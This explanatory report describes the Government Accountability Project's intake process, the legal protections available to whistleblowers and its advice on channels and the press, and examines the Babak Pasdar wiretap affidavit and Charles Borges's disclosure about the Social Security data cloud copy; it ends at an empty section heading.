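# The Government Accountability Project: Legal Support for Whistleblowers and Technology Workers

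## How the Government Accountability Project takes on and represents a whistleblower

The Government Accountability Project (GAP) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that gives whistleblowers legal advice, represents them, and helps them put evidence before regulators, Congress and the press. A whistleblower is someone who discloses evidence of wrongdoing or danger, usually learned at work, that they reasonably believe to be true. GAP has no connection with the Government Accountability Office, an agency of Congress. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, founded GAP in 1977. Louis Clark, its executive director, joined in 1978, and Tom Devine, its legal director, joined in 1979. GAP reports in *Truth-Telling in Government* (2020), its guide for federal workers, that it has assisted more than 8,000 whistleblowers. That is nearly 190 a year, far more than an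 office of its size could take through litigation. Just Security's author biography, *Tom Devine*, credits Devine with having "formally or informally assisted" over 7,000 people, so GAP's total probably includes many people it advised but did not represent.

GAP had 23 employees and 60 volunteers in 2024, according to Civic Intelligence's *Government Accountability Project*, a profile compiled from GAP's tax filing. It took in $4.43 million that year and spent $3.46 million. In 2022 it reported 24 employees, revenue of $2.94 million and expenses of $3.59 million, according to its *2022 GAP 990 Public Inspection Copy* (2024). Contributions and grants supplied $3.13 million of the 2024 revenue. Past funders include the Open Society Foundations and the Rockefeller Family Fund, according to InfluenceWatch's *Government Accountability Project (GAP)*, a profile critical of GAP's politics. Attorney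 fees brought in another $1.22 million in 2024, an unusually large sum for GAP, which had earned $82,525 from all its services in 2023. Without those fees, GAP would have run a deficit for the fourth year in a row.

### A patchwork of laws

*Truth-Telling in Government* counts more than 60 U.S. federal statutes that protect whistleblowers in some way, in addition to state and local laws. Which laws apply depends on who employs the whistleblower, what they report and whom they tell.

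The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants. It protects them when they report violations of a law or regulation, abuse of authority, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last category matters for technical staff because it covers warnings of serious, concrete danger even when nobody has broken a law. A disagreement over policy qualifies only if the employee can point to consequences of one of these kinds. Employees can tell a manager, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), Congress or a journalist, but a public disclosure loses protection if the information is classified or a statute forbids its release.

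Employees of federal contractors have similar rights under a different statute, but reporters are not among the recipients it permits. Intelligence workers may report only through specified official channels. Employees of private companies rely mostly on laws that Congress wrote for particular subjects, such as nuclear safety, transport or investor protection. The Department of Labor enforces 23 of these laws, and their deadlines for complaining of retaliation vary. An employee has 30 days under the Clean Air Act and 180 days under the law on nuclear safety. An employee whose concern none of these laws covers may have no federal claim. Dana Gold, GAP's director of advocacy and strategy, made this point about privately held technology companies in 2024, in remarks quoted in *Government Accountability Project*, a directory entry by the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

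### Applying for help

Whistleblowers request help from the Government Accountability Project (GAP) through a web form, the *Online Intake Application*. Before the first question, they must accept a disclaimer that GAP does not represent them until it has sent written notice and they have signed a retainer agreement, and that a request for more information does not mean it has taken the case. Applicants may state that their case involves classified information but must not reveal any. GAP also strongly suggests filling in the form on a personal computer.

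The form then asks what kind of employer the applicant works for, including whether a private-sector company is publicly traded or a contractor to one that is, which helps establish which whistleblower laws apply. Applicants who have already reported a problem must state what they disclosed, to whom, who else in the organisation found out, and what the organisation did about it. If retaliation followed, GAP asks what happened, when, who decided on it, what reason was given, and whether the employer treated others more leniently for the same alleged offence. People who have not yet reported anything answer a shorter set of questions. GAP also accepts requests from journalists, lawyers and public interest groups who are working with an inside source. Applicants must list any earlier approach to Congress, an inspector general, a regulator or the press. Anyone who already has a lawyer must upload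 an email showing that the lawyer does not object.

The Government Accountability Project (GAP) wants only that email at this stage. On its intake page, GAP tells applicants not to send evidence and reserves the right to destroy any it did not request. If it needs documents, it gives instructions for sending them securely. The rule limits what can leak from the intake system and keeps GAP from receiving material the sender had no right to take.

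Review can take up to a month, and GAP warns that it cannot guarantee a prompt decision. It receives hundreds of requests a year. It looks for cases that could have an effect beyond the individual client, either by challenging a practice that affects many people or by setting a precedent for later whistleblowers. It does not take small-scale disputes, pure discrimination claims of the kind handled by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, claims for unemployment or workers' compensation (unless the denial looks like a reprisal), or scam victims' cases. GAP also turns away cases that fit its mission when it lacks the staff, so a refusal does not mean that a case lacks merit. It refers people elsewhere when it can.

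GAP expects clients who can pay to do so, at about $85 to $175 an hour, which it describes as a fraction of what private lawyers charge. The initial consultation is free, and ability to pay is not the main factor in whether GAP takes a case. If a client is unemployed and without resources, GAP works free of charge until that person finds work again. GAP also asks clients to cover litigation expenses, such as depositions and travel, as far as they are able; clients who win or settle can usually recover these. It sometimes takes a deposit, which it keeps in a separate trust account.

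The greatest risk for an applicant is missing a filing deadline. Some retaliation claims expire after 30 days and others after three years, and GAP takes no responsibility for warning applicants that a deadline is close. An engineer whose only claim arises under the Clean Air Act could apply to GAP on the day of dismissal, wait the full month for an answer, and have almost no time left to file. GAP advises applicants to consult a lawyer promptly about deadlines, which in practice means a lawyer outside GAP while the application is pending.

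### How far the promise of confidentiality goes

The Government Accountability Project (GAP) promises applicants that it will not share names or content with anyone outside the organization without consent. It cites Rule 1.18 of the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, under which a person who consults a lawyer about possible representation is a "prospective client". The lawyer owes that person a duty of confidentiality even after declining the case. GAP also tells applicants that attorney-client privilege covers what they write. The duty of confidentiality stops a lawyer from volunteering information, while privilege allows the lawyer to refuse when a court or an opponent demands it.

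GAP says it has twice defeated subpoenas in federal court that would have forced it to reveal names. One was in *United States v. Garde*, a case against the Department of Justice that the federal district court in Washington decided in 1987; the appeal was dismissed. The other involved the supermarket company Food Lion. GAP's account doesn't include the courts' reasons, which would matter to an applicant today. A judge may refuse to enforce a subpoena because the communications are privileged, or on the narrower ground that the party seeking the names has not tried other ways of getting them. A ruling on the narrower ground would give the next person much less protection. The cases are good evidence that GAP will fight to protect a client's name, but they are weaker evidence that it would always win.

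Privilege is also limited to what a client and a lawyer tell each other for the purpose of legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, which remain open to discovery, or the traces a person leaves on an employer's systems, such as browsing history on a company laptop, a log of downloaded files or a message sent from a work account. An employer can read its own logs without asking a court, and some courts have held that an employee who writes to a lawyer through a work account gives up the privilege. These risks are the reason for the advice to use a personal computer.

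Storing evidence with a lawyer protects it well against loss and tampering but offers only limited protection against a subpoena. *Truth-Telling in Government* recommends the practice on the grounds that privilege will shield the evidence, which is too optimistic. A document that existed before the client sought advice generally does not become privileged when it moves to a lawyer's office, and a court can still order its production.

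Intake is confidential but not anonymous. GAP knows who the applicant is and keeps it secret. The form asks for a name, email address, street address, employer and job title, and AIWI lists GAP as offering no anonymous intake. GAP recommends the Tor browser to applicants worried about surveillance, but Tor hides where a connection comes from and cannot hide a name typed into a form. A lawyer would struggle to give useful advice without the applicant's details, because the choice among 60 statutes depends on the person's employer and position. Someone who wants no one to know their identity will need to look elsewhere, and will get less specific advice there.

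### Evidence and the choice of channel

Once GAP has taken a case, it can help the whistleblower from a first disclosure through to a trial. According to AIWI, GAP provides legal work and help with evidence in-house, while partner organisations provide media support, digital security, money and psychological support. The same entry says GAP's lawyers are admitted in Maryland, Florida and the District of Columbia, so a claim under another state's law would normally need local counsel too.

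The Government Accountability Project (GAP) advises employees to start gathering evidence before anyone outside the workplace hears of the problem. They should keep a dated log of what happened, whom they told and what followed, along with copies of supporting emails and memos. They should first make sure they are allowed to take documents and, if unsure, leave the originals in the office and photograph or lawfully copy them. Where copying is too risky, GAP's guide suggests filing a duplicate under an innocuous name on the employer's own system so that investigators can find it later. This is in tension with the guide's advice to follow workplace rules and give the employer no other reason for dismissal, so a client should ask a lawyer before trying it. The guide is for federal workers and contractors, and it notes that companies have sought criminal charges against employees for taking documents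 and have sued over non-disclosure agreements. GAP points corporate employees to a separate handbook by Devine and Tarek Maassarani, listed in its *What is a Whistleblower?*.

*Truth-Telling in Government* cites a 2011 survey in which over 95% of whistleblowers tried internal channels first. Nearly all whistleblower laws protect reports to managers, and GAP recommends presenting the matter as a problem to solve and keeping a record of the response. But reporting to a manager identifies the whistleblower. Inspectors general accept confidential and anonymous reports, but in GAP's experience they are slow, react more to outside controversy than to an insider's complaint, and in the worst cases investigate the whistleblower.

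Federal employees can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, which receives their disclosures and complaints of retaliation. If the Office finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it requires the head of the agency concerned to investigate and report. The whistleblower may comment on the report. The Office then judges whether the report is adequate and sends the whole file to the President and Congress. It cannot make an agency change anything. Its first review should take 15 days but has often taken months or years. GAP considers the procedure excellent when combined with other channels but unlikely to achieve much alone.

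Members of Congress can attract attention, question an agency in public and ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, but a single member has no direct authority over the executive branch. Members usually forward complaints to the agency with questions that may reveal that someone inside has talked. GAP tries to find a member who sits on a relevant committee and has a known interest in the subject.

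The guide's advice implies an order of steps, though it doesn't set a fixed one. The employee talks to a lawyer and to their family, makes a plan, and in most cases raises the matter internally. Next, they report to a body named in the relevant statute, which secures the legal claim. They then go to Congress and the press to add pressure. This order matters most for contractors, whom GAP advises to consider using the recipients listed in their statute before they speak to a journalist. GAP has argued, with some success, that such laws implicitly cover disclosures to the press and advocacy groups, since investigators draw on public sources. Civic Intelligence records that, in a case for two contract farmers who had raised concerns about the poultry company Perdue, an administrative law judge accepted that whistleblowing through non-governmental organisations counted under a food safety law.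 Because this was a single ruling under one statute, it offers other whistleblowers little protection.

Meanwhile, GAP looks for allies who could use what the client knows, including advocacy groups, officials, scientists and colleagues willing to corroborate it. The guide calls this "information matchmaking". An isolated employee is easy to discredit, and GAP reasons that an employer will hesitate to attack someone whose evidence several outside groups are already using. GAP can also speak for the client, and says it often works with investigators, regulators and law enforcement agencies to convey clients' concerns. Having a lawyer carry the messages adds a layer of privilege that a journalist or an advocacy group cannot offer.

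### Dealing with reporters

GAP regards press coverage as useful in itself and as a way to make officials act. It advises clients to research a reporter's record, to expect an investigation to last months or years, and not to take the story to a competitor out of impatience. It also advises them to agree on terms before sharing information, because a conversation is on the record unless both sides agree otherwise, which means the reporter may publish what was said and the source's name. The guide uses "off the record" to mean that the reporter may not publish the information but may use it to check facts with another source. "On background" allows publication without naming or identifying the source. "Not for attribution" allows quotation with a general description of the source, such as "a government official".

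Even journalists often confuse these terms, none of which is legally binding. No general federal law lets reporters protect their sources, and state protections vary. GAP therefore recommends that whistleblowers speak off the record or on background until they and the journalist trust each other, unless retaliation has already begun.

### Retaliation, and the decision to go public

Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who alleges retaliation must show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew of it, that the employer took a harmful action such as dismissal or demotion, and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in that action, which is an easy standard to meet. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Federal law also protects "duty speech", a disclosure made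 as part of the employee's normal job, but in these cases the employee must also prove that the employer meant to punish them. This puts inspectors, auditors and safety reviewers at a real disadvantage, because their job is to report faults.

Although these rules favour employees, few whistleblowers win a ruling. In 2020 GAP reported that administrative judges at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, ruled against whistleblowers in over 90% of decisions on the merits. The Labor Department office that handles most private-sector complaints found violations in fewer than 2% of them. These figures are six years old and leave out settlements, which GAP calls the most common successful outcome at the Office of Special Counsel. Even so, the low success rates are why GAP treats litigation as one source of pressure among several. It sometimes sues before the harm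 is complete. In 2026 it joined three partner groups in suing to stop the Defense Department from firing the publisher, the editor-in-chief and a reporter of the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, according to Lawyers for Good Government's *L4GG Sues Pentagon to Halt Retaliatory Firings*.

Whistleblowers must show that their employer knew of the disclosure, which is harder if they stayed anonymous. An anonymous employee is safer from reprisal for a time, but if the employer guesses correctly and dismisses them on a pretext, they may be unable to prove that it knew. Going public establishes that knowledge. It may also deter reprisal, because the employer can expect publicity for whatever it does next, and it gives reporters a person to write about. However, the Government Accountability Project warns that going public can destroy professional relationships and provoke an all-out conflict.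 Going public also cuts the client off from further evidence inside the organisation. The organisation advises clients to stay anonymous for as long as possible and to come forward when harm is imminent or the employer already suspects the right person. Many clients have less choice, because the employer can often identify them without a name if they complained internally first or if only a few people had access to the information.

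Even a successful case can take years. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal whom GAP represented, learned in 2003 that the government planned to cancel marshals on long-distance flights during a terrorist alert. He told a supervisor and three inspector general field offices, all of whom declined to act, and then told the press. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew the plan after a public outcry. The department fired MacLean in 2006, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015.

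## Babak Pasdar and the wireless carrier, 2003 to 2008

Babak Pasdar, a computer security consultant, brought GAP an allegation about a private company when, in Tom Devine's view, he had no legal rights as a whistleblower. He had worked on the network of a major US wireless carrier in 2003. Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide for technology employees considering speaking out, says the network equipment company Juniper Networks recruited him for the job. In February 2008, while Congress was deciding whether to shield telephone companies from lawsuits over government surveillance, he described what he had found there in a sworn statement for GAP.

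### The Quantico Circuit

Pasdar dated his discovery to September 2003, according to *Telco Spying Accusations Widen* (Mark, 2008). He was moving the carrier's branch offices and affiliates onto a new security system built around firewalls, which filter traffic between networks and can log it. Two of the carrier's long-time consultants worked with him. *Dude, That's What They Want* (emptywheel, 2008), a blog commentary, quotes much of his statement about what happened next.

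Pasdar overheard the consultants talking about skipping a site, and objected that they should move all of them. One replied that this site was different, that it was the "Quantico Circuit", a 45-megabit-per-second line that carried voice and data, and that it should have no firewall. Pasdar suggested moving it anyway with an "Any-Any" rule, a firewall setting that lets everything through. The carrier could then log the source, destination and type of each communication, and add restrictions later. The consultant did not think that was what "they" wanted.

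Pasdar kept pressing, and the carrier's director of security drove to the data centre that evening. In Democracy Now!'s April 2008 broadcast interview, *Telecom Whistleblower Discovers Circuit that Allows Access to All Systems*, Pasdar recalled the director wagging a finger in his face. The director told him to forget about the circuit and move on, or the carrier would find somebody who would. After the director left, Pasdar asked the consultant whether it was unusual to give a third party open access when the carrier put firewalls around even its own offices. "Dude, that's what they want," the consultant said. When Pasdar asked whether the circuit had any logging or access list, the consultant shook his head and said he didn't think so.

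Pasdar saw for himself how the carrier had set up the line. It ran into the core network, and he found no apparent restriction between it and the billing system, text messaging, fraud detection, the website and almost everything else in the data centre. He inferred that whoever was at the other end could look up customers' records and tap their calls and messages. He did not report seeing anyone do so, and when Democracy Now! asked him where the information went, he said he didn't know. The line's name suggested that the government was at the other end, because the FBI has its academy and its electronic surveillance headquarters at Quantico, Virginia. But nobody in the passages that emptywheel quotes tells Pasdar who "they" were.

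The missing logs suggest that the government wanted no record of what it did, though they are weaker evidence of this than the blog emptywheel took them to be. Pasdar also found that the carrier's logging system was missing as many as 75% of the logs that its equipment generated, so the company might have left one more line unrecorded through carelessness. But carelessness does not easily explain why, when Pasdar then offered to fix the problem without affecting the third party's access, a senior manager came out at night to stop him.

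The circuit Pasdar reported may have had a lawful purpose. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, required carriers to build interception into their systems, and the FBI then linked the largest telephone and internet companies to about 40 of its own offices and Quantico. The New York Sun's *Privacy in Question Over FBI Data Transfers* reports that when a carrier received a government order, it sent the suspect's data to the FBI over these links. An FBI section chief told the Washington Post that all the telecom circuits at Quantico ran one way, from the carrier, and that a circuit of the kind Pasdar described did not exist. Pasdar replied that the FBI should then have no concern about an investigation. He also argued that a lawful interception line needs detailed logs, a chain of custody for evidence and protection for customers who are not under investigation,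 and that he would have been the person to install those controls.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the carrier chose what to send in response to each order, or whoever was at the other end could take data directly from the carrier's systems. In the first case, the line was an ordinary wiretap link. In the second, the carrier had no way to check that only what a court had allowed was taken. An engineer could have settled the question by examining the equipment. Pasdar's statement alone could not settle it, because he knew which controls he had not installed but could not rule out others elsewhere on the line.

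### Why a sworn statement

Pasdar signed a seven-page affidavit on 28 February 2008 and gave it to GAP. An affidavit is a written statement that a named person makes under oath, and someone who knowingly lies in one risks prosecution. An anonymous leak can reveal as much, but its readers must rely on the journalist's judgement of a source they cannot question. Lawmakers can quote an affidavit, compare it with other testimony and call its author to answer questions, and he cannot easily change his story afterwards. A whistleblower can also write one from memory, without taking the employer's documents. An affidavit can still be wrong. Nobody had cross-examined Pasdar, and on some points, such as the absence of logs, he was repeating what a consultant believed.

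The affidavit does not name the carrier. Pasdar told Democracy Now! that he was under a nondisclosure agreement and wanted to prompt an investigation. Leaving out the name may have lowered his risk of being sued, but it was not a complete defence, since such agreements usually cover what a consultant learns as well as the client's identity. It also did little to hide the company. Wired magazine noticed that his claims were nearly identical to allegations in a lawsuit against Verizon Wireless. Verizon Wireless declined to comment for RCR Wireless's article *Whistleblower links wireless carrier to warrantless wiretaps*. GAP now names Verizon in its profile of Pasdar.

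Devine, who appeared with Pasdar in the Democracy Now! interview, said that speaking out had been "a little bit easier" for Pasdar because his contract had expired and the carrier could no longer dismiss him. Devine also argued for jury trials for whistleblowers, saying that federal employees had won only two of 193 appeals under the Whistleblower Protection Act since October 1994. The Act did not cover Pasdar, a consultant to a telephone company, so GAP was using the publicity around his case to improve the law for other whistleblowers.

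### When Pasdar first went to Congress

Accounts disagree about when Pasdar discovered the circuit. The profile on GAP's *National Security* page (2025) places the discovery in 2008, the year of the affidavit, but the date given in the affidavit, September 2003, is the better one. According to the profile, the circuit also secretly rerouted and captured all customers' mobile communications, which goes well beyond the access Pasdar reported.

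His earlier dealings with Congress are harder to establish. Tech Worker Handbook states that he testified to several congressional committees in January 2006, and that his testimony led to a $233 billion class action against Verizon. Reports from March 2008 make more limited claims. Mother Jones wrote that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had known of Pasdar for some time, and that he went public because the Bush administration had blocked every attempt to investigate his charges privately. RCR Wireless noted that his claims closely resembled those in a 2006 lawsuit, but did not connect him to it. If Pasdar was the source for the lawsuit, it repeats his allegation and does not corroborate it.

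### The vote on immunity

The lawsuits concerned the Terrorist Surveillance Program, under which the National Security Agency intercepted international communications without warrants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The New York Times revealed the programme in late 2005, and customers and interest groups filed dozens of suits against the companies they believed had helped. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008), a report for Congress, sets out the arguments for and against immunity for the companies. Supporters argued that companies would stop cooperating with intelligence agencies if cooperation exposed them to lawsuits. Opponents argued that immunity would remove the penalties that deter unlawful wiretapping and leave customers without a remedy.

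In February 2008 the Senate passed a surveillance bill that included immunity for the carriers, and President Bush promised to veto any bill without it. The House had to respond, but its members had little information because the administration was withholding documents and a federal court had ordered the carriers neither to confirm nor to deny that they had taken part. Any member could read Pasdar's affidavit. It reached them in the few weeks when it could still affect the vote, and before immunity could end the lawsuits in which a judge might order the companies to produce evidence.

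Pasdar came forward on 5 March, according to a letter reproduced by the legal research blog beSpacific. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, and two of his subcommittee chairmen, Ed Markey and Bart Stupak, sent the letter to all members of the House the next day. They wrote that a major wireless company "may have given" a government body access to every communication on its network, and urged members not to "vote in the dark". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was suing AT&T, paired Pasdar's account with that of Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who had described a secret room for monitoring customers' traffic. Klein's account made it more plausible that carriers were giving the government broad access, but it could not confirm what Pasdar had seen at another company.

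By 12 March every House office had a copy of the affidavit. That day Devine signed a letter on behalf of GAP, joining 33 other organisations. EFF published it as *Groups Urge Further Investigation of Telecom's Actions Before Any Vote* (2008). The signatories included allies of librarians and booksellers, taxpayer groups, civil libertarians of the left and right, and several small whistleblower organisations. They asked who was at the other end of the circuit, how long it had operated, who had paid for it, and whether it was legal. They wanted hearings before any vote. They were careful to write "if" Pasdar and Klein were telling the truth. The letter is a good example of GAP's "information matchmaking".

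Later that month the House passed a version without immunity, which EFF welcomed in its *Press Releases* (2008). Murtagh, a supporter of Pasdar who had signed the 12 March letter for a doctors' group, later wrote that people credited Pasdar with turning the House against immunity. The dates count against this, because Dingell, Markey and Stupak had already opposed immunity on 8 February, in a letter from Ed Markey's office titled *Markey, Dingell, Stupak Call for Congress to Reject Telecomm Immunity* (2008). They complained then that the administration would not brief them. The affidavit gave them a concrete example for an argument they were already making. It may also have persuaded some undecided members, but no vote count shows that it did.

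The House held this position for about three months. In June it passed a compromise bill that restored a form of immunity. The Senate approved the bill in July by 69 votes to 28, according to PBS's *Senate OKs Wiretapping Measure with Telecom Immunity*, and Bush signed it on 10 July.

### An allegation that nobody tested

Under the new law, a judge had to dismiss a lawsuit if the Attorney General certified one of two things and "substantial evidence" supported the certification. The first was that the company had helped with the surveillance programme after receiving written assurances that the President had authorised it and that it was lawful. The second was that the company had not given the help alleged. A suit could therefore end without any ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal.

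Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* records that a federal judge in California dismissed the claims against the telephone companies in June 2009, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012. It also records that the suits against the government lasted longer and that the government won them.

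The courts based these rulings on the immunity law and did not decide whether the Quantico Circuit existed or what it carried. A trial might not have decided this either, because EFF's file on the Verizon cases lists a notice dropping Verizon Wireless as a defendant, apparently in early 2007, a year before the affidavit. The immunity law dealt with help given to a National Security Agency programme, whereas the name of Pasdar's circuit suggested a link to the FBI. The two may have been connected, since the FBI could share what it collected with the agency, but only an investigation with access to the carrier's records could have shown this. The accounts of the case describe no official finding of a connection.

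Pasdar seems to have suffered no harm from going public. He was running his own security company, Bat Blue, at the time, and he told Democracy Now! that he was taking a personal and professional risk. The accounts do not mention a lawsuit over the nondisclosure agreement. He later founded Acreto, another security company. His experience is a poor guide for an employee, because he had no job at the carrier to lose and more than four years had passed since he worked there.

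### Other technology workers

GAP has also given technology workers a platform without representing them. On 16 December 2021, it held a live discussion on Twitter with the National Whistleblower Center, another advocacy group, after Elon Musk urged his followers to "Blow the whistle on Tesla!" and linked to a novelty whistle. GAP's *Advocacy Organizations Host Live Event on Elon Musk's Anti-Whistleblower Rhetoric* reports that Cristina Balan, an engineer who worked at Tesla from 2010 to 2014 and helped design the Model S battery pack, joined the discussion.

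Balan said that Tesla retaliated against her and tried to defame her after she raised safety concerns about floor mats in the Model S. When she joined the company, she had to sign an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration, a private alternative to court, and she later had to go through a second arbitration. She was in touch with three other people at Tesla who were trying to stop serious safety problems and were afraid because of what had happened to her. Devine discussed how the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, affects nondisclosure agreements. The event report does not describe Balan as GAP's client.

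The clients GAP names publicly come mostly from government. Besides Pasdar, its national security page lists Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he disclosed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), and four former NSA staff who objected to the agency's choice of data collection system. All of them were technologists, but their disclosures concerned a government agency. GAP's separate page of current clients features federal employees and experts who advised federal departments, and nobody from a technology company. GAP says that the list is incomplete and that some clients prefer to remain anonymous.

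## Charles Borges and the Social Security database, 2025 to 2026

Unlike Pasdar, Charles Borges, one of GAP's federal clients, had legal protection and copies of his employer's documents. He became chief data officer of the Social Security Administration (SSA) in January 2025, after 22 years in the Navy and several civilian data jobs in government. On 26 August 2025, GAP sent Congress and the Office of Special Counsel its *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), an 18-page letter with exhibits. Borges alleged that SSA employees who had come from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk founded, had copied the records behind every Social Security number into a cloud system outside the control of the agency's security staff.

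### The cloud copy

The database, NUMIDENT, holds the information people give when they apply for a Social Security card, including their name, address, phone number, date and place of birth, race, ethnicity and citizenship, and their parents' names and Social Security numbers. SSA has issued more than 450 million Social Security numbers, some to people who have since died. GAP said more than 300 million Americans were at risk.

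On 10 June 2025, four days after the Supreme Court lifted an injunction that had limited DOGE's access to SSA records, John Solly asked SSA's technology staff for a cloud environment that could hold NUMIDENT. The stated purpose was to improve how the agency exchanges data, and Borges did not think such a project was dangerous in itself. By the next day, the DOGE staff wanted a test environment, and then full administrative control of it. Developers normally test software on sanitised data because test systems have looser controls than public-facing systems.

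A career official sent a formal risk assessment to Aram Moghaddassi, SSA's chief information officer, on 12 June. Moghaddassi had worked for DOGE at the Labor Department and for two of Musk's companies. The official pointed out that the project had no "authority to operate", the approval a federal system needs before it handles sensitive data. Its developers could import NUMIDENT and other live records, open services to the public internet, and install cloud tools that the government had not approved. According to the assessment, unauthorised access to NUMIDENT would have a "catastrophic impact" on beneficiaries and programmes. That phrase, which news reports and advocacy groups later repeated, refers only to the severity of a breach. The overall risk score, which combined severity and likelihood, was "very high". The official recommended keeping live data out, involving the division that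 normally runs SSA's cloud, and obtaining the missing approval.

Officials gave DOGE administrative access on 24 June but held back the data until they understood how to monitor it. The next day they referred the transfer to Michael Russo, a former chief information officer whom Wired had described as aligned with DOGE, and told him it involved live data. He replied "Approved". On 15 July Moghaddassi signed a provisional authorisation. "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk", he wrote, and he accepted all the risks.

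These documents are strong evidence that officials knew of the danger and went ahead, but not that anyone stole or misused the records. Borges had no access to the environment and relied partly on what colleagues told him. Moghaddassi also had a defence, since SSA policy required the chief information officer to approve high-risk requests. GAP answered that he had approved a project run by his own associates, in cloud accounts he owned, without any independent check.

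### How GAP built the letter

GAP cited three sections of the US Code in the opening paragraph of its letter. Section 2302 of title 5 forbids reprisals against federal employees for protected disclosures. Section 1213 sets out the Office of Special Counsel's procedure for handling those disclosures, and section 7211 protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress. These sections gave Borges a legal basis for sending the letter and each recipient a legal basis for receiving it.

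The subject line lists four of the five kinds of wrongdoing that section 2302 covers and leaves out gross waste of funds. GAP then tied each event to a category or to particular laws.

| Event in 2025 | How GAP classified it |
|---|---|
| Mid-March: DOGE staff receive access to databases, including the power to edit, without the normal approval | Potential violations of tax confidentiality and computer fraud laws |
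| 21 March: staff receive instructions to restore access for two DOGE employees, a day after a court order barred it | Possible breach of the order, and potential violations of privacy, computer fraud and information security laws |
| 25 June: Russo approves the transfer of NUMIDENT | Gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, violation of law, and a substantial and specific threat to public health and safety |
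| 15 July: Moghaddassi accepts the risk | Abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, the same threat to the public, and a potential violation of law |

The phrase "reasonably believes" appears throughout because section 2302 protects an employee who has reasonable grounds for a disclosure, even if it turns out to be wrong. GAP's lawyers mostly kept to that standard, writing that officials had "potentially" broken a law. They were less careful in the conclusion, where they claimed that the disclosures "establish escalating federal law violations".

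Public health and safety is the weakest of the four categories, because a data leak does not physically injure anyone. GAP argued that a breach could cause people to lose their health care and food benefits. This argument mattered little, since a disclosure needs to fit only one category. A long footnote used press reports to describe the backgrounds of the DOGE staff, which was useful to journalists but added nothing to Borges's legal protection.

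According to the letter, Borges had also complained internally. He told his superiors of his concerns on 6 August, and one of them acknowledged that the agency might, at worst, have to reissue everyone's Social Security number. Over the next five days he wrote to two offices in the information technology department and to the DOGE staff. On 11 August one employee confirmed that the cloud accounts were self-administered and gave access to live data. Another sent him Russo's approval and Moghaddassi's authorisation. Borges then learned that SSA's lawyers had advised employees not to answer him.

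Borges obtained two of the most important documents through these internal reports. Because he had requested them as part of his job, the agency had less basis for accusing him of taking material improperly.

Borges's internal reporting took less than a week, and GAP then went through its usual sequence of outside channels in a single day, 26 August. The letter went to the chair and senior minority member of each of four committees, so both parties received it. Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight examine how the government operates, while Senate Finance and House Ways and Means are responsible for Social Security. Contacting every office at once prevented any single one from suppressing the letter, a sensible precaution given the Office of Special Counsel's record of delay.

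### Press coverage and the agency's reply

News organisations reported the allegation on the day GAP sent the letter, including Michigan Public (2025), which named Borges and GAP. This timing suggests that GAP had prepared reporters in advance, though the letter was detailed enough for a journalist to write from it alone. The letter describes the database without reproducing anyone's records, so GAP could show it to the press without exposing Borges to a charge of leaking personal data.

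FIPA's *300 million people's Social Security data is at risk*, a news report on a Canadian privacy association's site, is less precise than GAP about the data involved. It lists health diagnoses, income and banking information among the data that might leak, but GAP had mentioned those when describing everything SSA holds. NUMIDENT, as GAP describes it, contains none of them, although the risk assessment warned that developers could import other records too.

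By 28 August, Democrats in Congress had a fact sheet on the disclosure. Although GAP had addressed its letter to both parties, the version of the fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Larson (2025) paired the allegation with a warning about President Trump's "march toward authoritarianism".

SSA replied that the data was stored in a long-standing environment walled off from the internet, that senior career officials had administrative access with oversight by its security team, and that it knew of no compromise. SSA did not deny in its reply that a copy existed, but its account conflicted with the 11 August message, in which an SSA employee had described the accounts as self-administered. An independent inspection of the accounts could have resolved this conflict.

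### The resignation

Borges resigned on 29 August, three days after the disclosure. Common Dreams reported that he said he was leaving "involuntarily". He wrote to the SSA commissioner, Frank Bisignano, that the agency had made his duties "impossible to perform legally and ethically", and he complained of exclusion, isolation and a hostile work environment. GAP posted the letter on its website that evening and Borges declined to comment, according to FIPA's *Social Security whistleblower who claims DOGE mishandled Americans' sensitive data resigns*.

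The word "involuntarily" matters legally because the Merit Systems Protection Board presumes that a resignation is voluntary, and an employee who leaves voluntarily cannot challenge the departure as a dismissal. The Board treats a resignation as a dismissal if the employee proves that the agency made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had no real choice but to resign. Borges's letter seems to prepare that argument, but three days is a short period on which to base it, and he would probably also need to rely on his treatment in the weeks before. Accounts of the case do not record a formal retaliation claim, a ruling or a settlement.

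Borges's disclosure made little visible progress at the Office of Special Counsel. Debra Katz, another of his lawyers, said the Office had "kicked it to a different agency" without investigating, according to *Social Security Administration whistleblower Chuck Borges on PBS NewsHour*, a page from NCPSSM, which campaigns to protect Social Security. The Office's role is to order the agency concerned to investigate, and Katz's remark doesn't make clear whether it did so. Such orders have become rare. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites an analysis in which the Office referred only 27 of 2,535 disclosures for investigation in fiscal year 2025.

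### What the government admitted in January 2026

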